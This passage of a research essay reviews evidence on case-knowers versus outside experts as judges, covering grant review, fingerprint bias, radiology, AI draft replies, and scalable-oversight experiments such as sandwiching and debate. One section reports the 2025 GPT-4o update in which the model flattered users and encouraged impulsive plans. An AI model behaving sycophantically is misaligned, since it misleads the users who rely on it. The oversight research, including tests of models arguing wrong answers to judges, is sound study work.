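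In another study, doctors who had only just met their patients predicted survival well. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists to estimate, for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The estimates were realistic. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than their shortest estimate, as the oncologists had predicted.

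This fits the idea that strangers predict better, but there are other explanations. The question made the oncologists think about similar patients, which may have made them less optimistic about this one. Their patients also lived for a median of 12 months, and short survival is harder to predict. In Christakis and Lamont's study, the average overestimate was 795% for patients who died within 30 days and 71% for those who lived more than 180 days.

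A doctor who forecasts badly may still treat patients well. In Stevens and colleagues' study, hospital patients did slightly better when their own doctor treated them.

### Grant reviewers and work close to their own

Christakis and Lamont could not measure separately what doctors gained from knowing a patient and what they lost through bias. Danielle Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) separated the two effects for 93,558 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which committees of scientists scored between 1992 and 2005. Li treated a reviewer as close to an application if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer is an expert in a narrow field and also knows some of the applicant's earlier work, so they are only roughly comparable to a context holder.

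Li's method relies on bias and information having different effects. A biased reviewer favours close applications whether they are good or bad. An informed reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. In simplified form, her equation is

chance of funding = *a* + *bQ* + *cR* + *dRQ*

where *Q* is the application's quality and *R* is 1 if an influential reviewer is close to it and 0 if not. If *c* is positive, close applications get a boost regardless of quality, which is bias. If *d* is positive, quality makes more difference when a close reviewer is present, which is information.

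She needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications too. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research they describe, so she looked for papers they published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for the work. She then counted how often other researchers cited those papers.

Reviewers are more likely to have cited good scientists. To avoid mistaking quality for favouritism, Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

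She found that close members were both more biased and better informed. About 21% of applications won funding. Each additional close permanent member raised an application's chance by 0.5 percentage points regardless of its quality, about as much as 75 extra citations would have. But 100 extra citations raised the chance by 1.09 points when a permanent member was close to the application, compared with 0.67 points when none was.

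Committee members' information improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li simulated what would have happened if committees had treated close applications like any others. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

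Citations are an imperfect reference because they come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates a fashionable method, its reviewers will look well informed when they fund it. Li also says in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a clubby field may put off students from minorities or rural universities, a harm that citations don't capture.

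Her 2013 paper also models why a committee might listen to someone it knows is biased. In an invented example, applications are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and funding is worthwhile only if quality averages more than 60. The committee can't judge quality itself, but one reviewer can. That reviewer likes the field and recommends everything above 40. The recommended applications average 70, so the committee should follow the advice even though some of them don't deserve the money. If the reviewer recommends everything above 10, the average falls to 55 and the committee should ignore the advice. By the same reasoning, a family doctor who is slightly too fond of a patient is still worth listening to.

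### What changed fingerprint examiners' minds

Fingerprint examiners usually have no personal tie to a suspect, so experiments with them show how much information alone can bias a judge. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had called a match in a real criminal case about five years earlier. A colleague told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings.

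The examiners had agreed to be tested sometime in the coming year but did not know this was the test. They were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints. One called the pair a match again, three now said it was not a match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a tiny sample, and the false story was an unusually strong hint. No comparison group re-examined their old cases without the story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency seems unlikely to explain most of them, because two other experienced examiners who had not heard the story confirmed all five matches.

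Context is relevant if it should change the answer to the question the judge has to settle; otherwise it can only sway the judge. The story about an FBI mistake was irrelevant to the examiners because it cannot change whether the ridges on two prints correspond. But the price of a drug can be relevant, since it can change whether a higher dose will help.

A fact can be relevant to one question but not to another. A patient's finances don't affect whether a dose exceeds the safe maximum, but they may determine whether the patient will take it. A suspect's criminal record may help the police decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't help examiners compare fingerprints. Even so, Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint examiners learn about suspects' criminal history more than 40% of the time. He adds that experience does not protect them from bias and may increase it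 by strengthening their expectations.

Relevant information can bias people too. An examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but seeing it first may lead them to look for its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Dror's remedy, linear sequential unmasking, is to reveal information in a fixed order. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. Any other relevant information comes later, if the examiner needs it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information should come first.

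People who check AI outputs could do something similar. The specialist could read the patient's record and write down a plan before seeing the AI system's recommendation. This would take longer and so remove some of the benefit of using AI, but there is reason to think that seeing the AI's answer first does harm. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with possible matches from a computer search. They saw a stronger resemblance when the computer had supposedly given a match a higher similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. In this task, 74% of participants identified someone as the criminal, though all the candidates were presumably innocent.

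A stranger to the case can be biased too. Dror describes a 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusion, because the second examiner already knew it. A specialist who reads an AI recommendation and then approves it is in much the same position.

A fixed order is harder to use with context holders, because the family doctor already knows the patient before looking at the record. The clinic can still hold back the AI's recommendation until the doctor has written down a plan, but this doesn't change the doctor's feelings for the patient.

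### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Chatbot users often know the case better than anyone, because they ask about their own plans, quarrels and symptoms. They also have the most reason to enjoy a flattering answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' liking for flattery contributed to the release of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that the model tended to please users by flattering or agreeing with them.

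Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had its own expert testers try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025.

The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It now says releasing the update was "the wrong call".

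The episode supports the charge against context holders, but the experts were not fully right either. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written standards for how its models should behave, yet they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It discovered the problem, which the small trial had missed, while monitoring early use, partly through user feedback.

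Timing may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may immediately give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and a month later regret following it. If so, asking the same user again later might correct some of the bias without bringing in a stranger.

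OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In some cases it has seen the model's memory of a user make sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. If it does, a chatbot with more details of the user's case could give worse advice, because those details would also reveal what the user wants to hear.

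This is only modest evidence that users prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI published no figures from the user trial, and the update changed several things at once, so users may have liked something other than the flattery. A better test would have people choose between two answers to their own question that differ only in how agreeable they are, and have strangers choose between the same two. If the people who asked chose the agreeable answer more often than the strangers did, the likely reason would be their stake in the question.

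OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when user trials look good, so in effect testers' concerns can now override users' approval.

### Keeping the knowledge without the attachment

Supporters of context can reply that the bias comes from the relationship with the patient, not from knowing the case. If so, a clinic could give the patient's record to a doctor who has never met the patient and get the benefit of context without the attachment. Christakis and Lamont similarly suggest a second opinion from an experienced doctor who has less contact with the patient.

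Li's results count against this reply. NIH rules already barred reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues. The bias she found came from reviewers whose only tie to the applicant was having cited their work. They probably chose their field because they thought it was important, and that interest may have given them both their knowledge and their bias. Li told the American Economic Association that getting reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest is "a much harder problem."

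Taking away a close judge's vote would not be enough either. In Li's model, the biased reviewer only advises the committee, and the advice still leads it to fund some weak applications. The committee could instead set a slightly higher bar for applications close to its permanent members. That might remove the average bias while keeping the reviewers' information, but reviewers who knew about the higher bar could exaggerate more to compensate.

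The fingerprint experiment also shows that information can bias someone who has no relationship with anyone involved. Dror calls it a "bias cascade" when biasing information passes from one person to the next. If a family doctor calls a patient unreliable in the notes, a specialist who reads them may dismiss a real side effect. It would probably be safer for the doctor to write that the patient has not collected the drug for two months, which describes what happened without judging the patient's character.

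Bias would have to be severe to make someone who knows the case worse than an outside expert at catching contextual errors. In the worked example, it would have to make that person miss another 50 of the 100 contextual errors before the expert caught as many. Those numbers are invented, but the real reviewers in Li's study also gained more from their knowledge than they lost to their bias.

The argument for a judge with no connection to the case is stronger when the relevant facts are on record and the person who knows the case badly wants a particular answer. How long a dying patient will live depends mainly on the disease, and a doctor who has never met the patient can learn much about the disease from the chart. But whether a patient will take a more expensive drug depends on facts that may not be in the chart.

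## Whether context can be written down for an outside expert

If someone had written in the chart that the patient stopped taking the drug when its price went up, the specialist would probably have rejected the higher dose too. An outside expert with a good enough file has both kinds of knowledge, so there would be little need to choose between experts and people who know the case. This requires people to record the relevant facts and experts to use them well.

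### Scans read with and without a history

Radiologists are often outside experts who may never meet the patient. They rely on the referring doctor's request, which describes the symptoms and perhaps asks a question. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviews 20 studies of how such information affects radiologists' reports. In most of the studies, the same radiologists read the same images twice, once with more information. The table shows four of the results.

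| Images | Added information | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A history that pointed to the abnormality | Abnormalities found | 38% | 84% |
| Foot X-rays | A drawing of where it hurt | Fractures found | 67% | 73% |
| X-rays of injured limbs | The exact site of the symptoms | Correct readings | 72% | 80% |
| CT scans of the brain | Mention of a possible stroke | Strokes found | 38% | 52% |

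The chest X-ray result comes from only seven cases. The stroke study compared different patients, so those whose doctors suspected a stroke may have had clearer signs of one. On MRI scans in the same study, radiologists found about 95% of strokes whether or not the request mentioned a possible stroke. Context probably helps most when the image is hard to read.

Other studies found smaller gains or none. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 study in which knowing the patient's history raised five experienced radiologists' accuracy on plain X-rays from 77% to 80%. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, two experienced radiologists benefited less from clinical information than a trainee did, although three readers are too few to generalise from. Castillo and colleagues gave the studies in their review a median quality score of four out of nine.

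A history can also mislead. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists reported nine abnormalities that were not there, and the history had suggested all nine. In a study of CT scans, the request contained wrong information in five cases, and three of those reports became less accurate after the radiologist read the request.

When the expert receives the context also matters. In a study of children's X-rays, the patient's history improved accuracy if radiologists read it before looking at the image, but not significantly if they read it afterwards. A radiologist who already knows where a child is in pain can look there more carefully, but one who learns this after forming an opinion may not search the image again. Dror's advice to examine the evidence first and reveal the context later may therefore reduce bias but lead radiologists to miss some abnormalities.

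### Details about the person asking

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Contextualized Evaluations* whether written context changes people's judgments of AI answers. For example, someone who asks whether coffee is good for them may need a different answer if they have high blood pressure. The researchers took 1,881 questions that seemed to need more context and had language models write an average of about nine follow-up questions for each, with possible answers. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers to describe an imaginary asker.

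Judges compared answers from two models, with or without these details. The models did not see the details when they wrote the answers. For each pair of models, paid raters judged 100 questions, with three raters on each, and five language models judged the full set. The table shows the percentage of questions each model won, leaving out ties.

| Models compared | People, no details | People, with details | Model judges, no details | Model judges, with details |
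|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

The details changed the model judges' winner in all three pairs, though one pair had been almost tied. The human raters' winner stayed the same in every pair. When the models that wrote the answers also received the details, the human raters changed their winner in two pairs, but they were then judging different answers.

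The human raters had to check both answers against each detail before choosing, so they had not simply ignored the details. With only 100 questions per pair, the study could have missed a modest change in their preferences. Still, it gives much better evidence that written context changes model judges' verdicts than that it changes people's.

The details also raised agreement among the model judges by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among the human judges rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gave fewer reasons based on style or tone. But judges can agree and still be wrong about what a user needs. Because the askers' details were invented, no real asker could say which answer suited them.

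### Doctors who reviewed an AI's interviews

An AI system could build the file itself by interviewing the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that questions patients by text but must leave any diagnosis or advice to a doctor. Actors played patients in 60 scripted cases. For comparison, they repeated each case with a less experienced primary care doctor and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, both of whom had to follow the same rule.

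An experienced primary care doctor then reviewed each case without knowing who had interviewed the patient. The reviewer saw the full conversation, a draft message to the patient, and a structured note covering the patient's account, any test findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. Reviewers could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. They could not question the patient themselves, and some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact patients.

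Other primary care doctors scored the outcome. They saw the conversation, the note and message before and after editing, and the script's correct diagnosis and recommended next steps. They approved of the reviewer's decision in 50% of g-AMIE's cases. They thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43%, and that there was too little information in only 7%.

The reviewers had a full transcript and a structured note, but their edits did not clearly help. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%. They improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, perhaps because those were worse to begin with. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and scorers may have had different ideas of what the notes were for.

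The scorers could notice missing information only if it mattered to the script. If a script doesn't mention money, for example, a reviewer can't miss the fact that the patient can't afford a drug. The study also had no medical record built up over years, no family member who knew better, and no actual clinic where a test might be hard to arrange. It therefore provides little evidence about contextual errors, and the 7% figure probably understates how often a reviewer of real cases would lack an important fact.

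A transcript also contains only what the interviewer asked about or the patient volunteered. Each script listed ten warning signs that an interviewer might check for. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of them, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants 52%, and the less experienced doctors 40%. Good clinicians would not ask about all ten in every case. But if a reviewer thinks of a question that the interviewer didn't ask, they have to send the patient for another consultation.

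### Faulty drafts that doctors approved

Doctors can also miss errors even when they have enough information to find them. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

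In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the doctors missed the error and between 35% and 45% sent the text unchanged, so at least a fifth edited it but left the error in.

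Missing context does not explain these results well. The message about the child included the signs of ketoacidosis, which a doctor can recognise without knowing the family. Likewise, current vaccine advice is the same for every patient in a given group. These are mostly domain errors, which doctors should be well placed to catch.

Lack of attention is a better explanation. Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the doctors less vigilant. Doctors may also have stopped considering other diagnoses once they had read a plausible one. But some may not have known the latest vaccine advice. All 20 doctors had drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing replies themselves.

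Doctors seem to rely on drafts less in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives an example of a doctor who kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or they may know things about their patients that the drafts leave out. But frequent editing does not prove that doctors catch the errors, since many of Biro's doctors edited faulty drafts and still missed the errors.

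A better experiment would test missing context and inattention separately. Researchers could give some doctors a longer patient history and others more time, and include some errors that doctors can spot from the message alone and others that they can spot only with the history. Missing context would be the likely cause if the longer history helped only with the second kind of error, while inattention would be more likely if extra time helped with both.

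### A model chosen by its agreement with searchers

People who know a case can also pass on some of their knowledge without explaining it, by showing which answers they prefer. Microsoft's search engine Bing uses this approach. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company collected ratings of search results from people who had made the searches for their own purposes. Developers then tried different language models and instructions, and used the combination that agreed best with the searchers to judge results on a large scale.

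The searchers' ratings gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one. The table shows how well different judges predicted these preferences.

| Judge | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | One twentieth |

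GPT-4 had one advantage over the human judges, because Microsoft had chosen its instructions by how well the resulting judgments agreed with searchers. This could exaggerate its accuracy if the instructions happened to suit the test data. Thomas and colleagues checked for this in a related experiment on a public set of news searches. They chose the instructions that did best on half the data and tested them on the other half. The chosen instructions beat the basic ones in all 1,000 random splits.

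GPT-4's agreement with the people who had set the topics depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. On the public data, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the instructions. Rewording the best version produced values from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some versions worked better. Developers would have had trouble finding a good version without the first-party ratings.

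A written explanation of which documents should count as relevant raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Having GPT-4 first rate how well a page matched the search and how trustworthy it was raised kappa by 0.21. Thomas and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 already knew enough about these public topics to guess what the searcher wanted. It could not guess in the same way why a particular patient stopped taking a drug.

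This method teaches a judge what searchers usually want, so it works better for evaluating a whole search engine than for approving a single output. If two people type the same words for different reasons, the model needs a description of each person's purpose to tell them apart. Bing's test data included such descriptions, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on ordinary searches without them.

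Developers could instead give the judge more information about each user, as Kempermann and colleagues did with users' profiles. But giving models the author's age, gender and race hardly helped them in Li, Zhou and colleagues' study of social media posts. A user's earlier conversations might help more, which developers could test by comparing how well a judge agrees with that user with and without them.

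### What stays out of the file

Often someone has recorded the relevant fact, but the expert doesn't see it. One study in Castillo and colleagues' review compared 315 scan requests with the referring doctors' notes. Missing or conflicting information in the request could have affected the radiologist's reading in 43% of cases. Software that searches the notes on the expert's behalf could fix some of this. In the blood pressure example, pharmacy records might show that the patient had stopped collecting the drug, though probably not why.

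Other facts are missing because nobody asked. In another study, patients with abdominal pain filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and past operations. Given the answers, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain in seven more of 100 cases, and another in four more. The chart can also be wrong about why the patient has come. In Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE with real patients, two people had to leave because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

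Experts may also leave out something they can see because they don't know that it matters. In a study of neck MRI scans, radiologists described abnormalities of the arteries that run through the neck bones only when the referring doctor asked about them, and then always did. The doctor therefore has to pass on the question as well as the facts, which requires knowing beforehand what will matter.

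Tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, is even harder to write down. A daughter may hear in her parent's voice that something is wrong but be unable to say what has changed. She can tell the specialist she is worried, but the specialist will have little basis for deciding how much weight to give her worry. Some knowledge that is hard to describe can be recorded in another form, such as the drawing of where a foot hurts or the ratings from Bing's searchers. But Bing had millions of ratings, and one family can't provide anything comparable.

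Privacy limits what people will share and who may read it. A patient might tell the family doctor about debts but not want them in a file that other clinicians can open. For Brodeur and colleagues' study, hospital staff had to remove identifying information from every transcript by hand before Google could analyse it. Seegmiller and colleagues focused on small models that hospitals can run themselves, partly because patients' messages are sensitive. The most capable outside judge may therefore not be allowed to see the full case.

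Even a complete file is useful only if the expert has time to read it. A short history takes little time to read, adding about 6.5 seconds to the reading of a chest X-ray in one study. A full interview takes much longer. Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as a complete text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's chat or its summary before the appointment, partly because research staff had to email these documents separately. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* warns that radiologists who work remotely may likewise read a scan without the clinical information if it takes too long to obtain.

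## Whether help can make up for missing expertise

The clinic could also leave the decision with the patient's daughter and give her an AI assistant with expertise in pharmacology. She already knows that the drug ran out two months ago, so she would need only enough help to notice a dangerous dose. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested several kinds of help for non-experts, mostly to learn how people could supervise AI systems with more knowledge than any expert. Their results also bear on whether help can make up for a layperson's missing expertise.

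### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help, called sandwiching because researchers pick a task on which the model's ability falls between that of ordinary people and that of experts. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by questioning it or training it further, without consulting experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts evaluate the result. If it falls short, the non-experts try another method. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice.

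Sandwiching uses the experts' judgment as the reference, so it cannot show that a layperson who knows the case is the better judge. It also needs tasks on which experts still outperform the model, and GPQA shows that these are getting rarer.

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment used answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with a language model about difficult multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a benchmark that draws on school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to answer each of these questions.

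| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts or careful readers | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and the estimates in the last row. But the figures for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if they were supervising a model on questions without known answers.

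In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent fewer messages on questions they got right, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. But people probably also ask more about hard questions, so the message counts do not prove this.

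Simple arithmetic supports the explanation, though. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57%, as the unaided participants did. If this person instead accepted the model's answer to every question they didn't know, and the model got 57% of those right, as it did overall when asked directly, they would score about 76%. That is almost exactly what participants with the model scored, and it doesn't require finding any of the model's mistakes.

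This strategy stops helping once the person has no knowledge that the model lacks. A better model may well answer every exam question a participant can, but it can't take into account that the patient's drug ran out unless someone tells it. So however good the model becomes, the daughter could still judge the patient's circumstances herself and rely on the model for pharmacology. That may be a sensible division of work, but nobody would be checking the pharmacology.

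### Confidence after online research

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and could chat with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for each answer.

The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly less often. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting all the model's answers.

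People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions each. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half also received research questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

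Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 got 75% right, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers. In the first group to take part, people with the list did significantly worse than those without it, but this did not happen in the second group.

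After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Average confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen, even though people can reasonably become a little more confident after looking for a mistake and finding none. Suppose people are 75% sure of an answer, and their research exposes 40% of mistakes and never casts doubt on a correct answer. Someone who finds no mistake should then be 83% sure. But when the answer is wrong, 40% of people will find the mistake and their confidence will drop to zero, which brings the average down to 50%. Since average confidence in wrong answers rose, participants were probably reading too much into weak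 support. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

The participants could partly tell good answers from bad ones, because they moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong. The result also depends on only the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. For those questions, experts thought that just 39% of the research questions on the list were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A newer model might write a better list. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help, not debates with several rounds.

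### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight. In a typical experiment, a question has two possible answers, and one model argues for each. Each model writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The models then respond to each other for a few rounds, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, chooses an answer. In some versions, the judge can ask questions during the debate.

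In a debate, a model can win by pointing out a flaw in its opponent's argument, so the judge does not have to find the flaw alone. Irving and his colleagues hoped that developers could train models to win these debates, and that honesty would be the best strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In the dose example, one model might argue that the higher dose fits the guideline, and the second that it exceeds the maximum on the packet. The daughter could settle this by reading the packet. But if the second model argued instead that the drug interacts badly with another drug, she would have to decide which model to believe.

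Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the researchers chose at random. The model therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered QuALITY questions about stories they were not allowed to read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which revealed only 3.5% of it on average. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser. Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and advisers, with accuracy of 78% after a debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

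Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones.

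These judges lacked case context rather than expertise, so their results don't show that debate can make up for missing expertise. QuALITY's questions are meant for any fluent English speaker with a college education who has read the story, and the judges had not read it. They were more like the specialist with an incomplete record than like the daughter. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information.

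The experiments are therefore better evidence about giving context to an outside expert. A specialist with no time to read ten years of records could have one model quote the passages that favour a higher dose and another quote those against it. This would help only with facts that someone had recorded, and the specialist would need to know that the quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues used software to verify the quotations in their experiments, and note that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

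In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges to compare missing information with missing skill. On questions about an article the judge could not see, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering unaided. Giving the judge the article improved accuracy more than debate did.

Debate helped little or not at all on questions in subjects such as mathematics and science, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Of the two judges that were moderately weaker than the debaters, GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than alone, but the other did not. The weakest judge did better alone. A judge apparently needs some ability to follow the arguments, which is a problem if the judge has no training in the field. But all these models are old, and a person may be better than a weak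 model at noticing when an argument makes no sense.

### Debates about COVID-19 and unfamiliar science

Two newer studies tested people on subjects they knew little about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o presented the arguments and had reference sources to cite, so the judges lacked some information as well as knowledge of the field.

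*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text. The table compares human judges' accuracy in the four studies.

| Study | What judges lacked | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
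|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | About 50% | 84% | About 50% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of COVID-19 research, and sources | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when judges had not read the story, but by only 7 to 16 points when they lacked knowledge of the subject. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differed, but it fits what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

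Carro and colleagues' result is also weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, which helps explain why accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing. The number of people who judged these debates, inferred from the percentages, was about 90, too few to show that 58% is better than guessing. Another group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read debates, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debates afterwards did not improve their accuracy further. Combining several judges' separate votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better than discussion, with 65% accuracy.

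People who were very confident after a debate were more often right. But a quarter of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were still wrong.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate was clearly better than a single adviser, partly because the adviser was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it did not. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. The real figure might be lower, because a model's own mistakes tend to be on harder questions.

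Debate therefore seems most useful as protection against an adviser that is often wrong or dishonest. When the adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested models that argued for answers they had chosen themselves. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing when the model was wrong but slightly more likely to reject its answer when it was right. Those extra rejections could be acceptable for a risky prescription but might not be for routine work.

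Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a leading model that simply argued for its own answer. Jain and colleagues also tried using debates to help their fact-checkers. The fact-checkers did no better or worse than without the debates, and may have ignored them.

### Critiques that the judge can check

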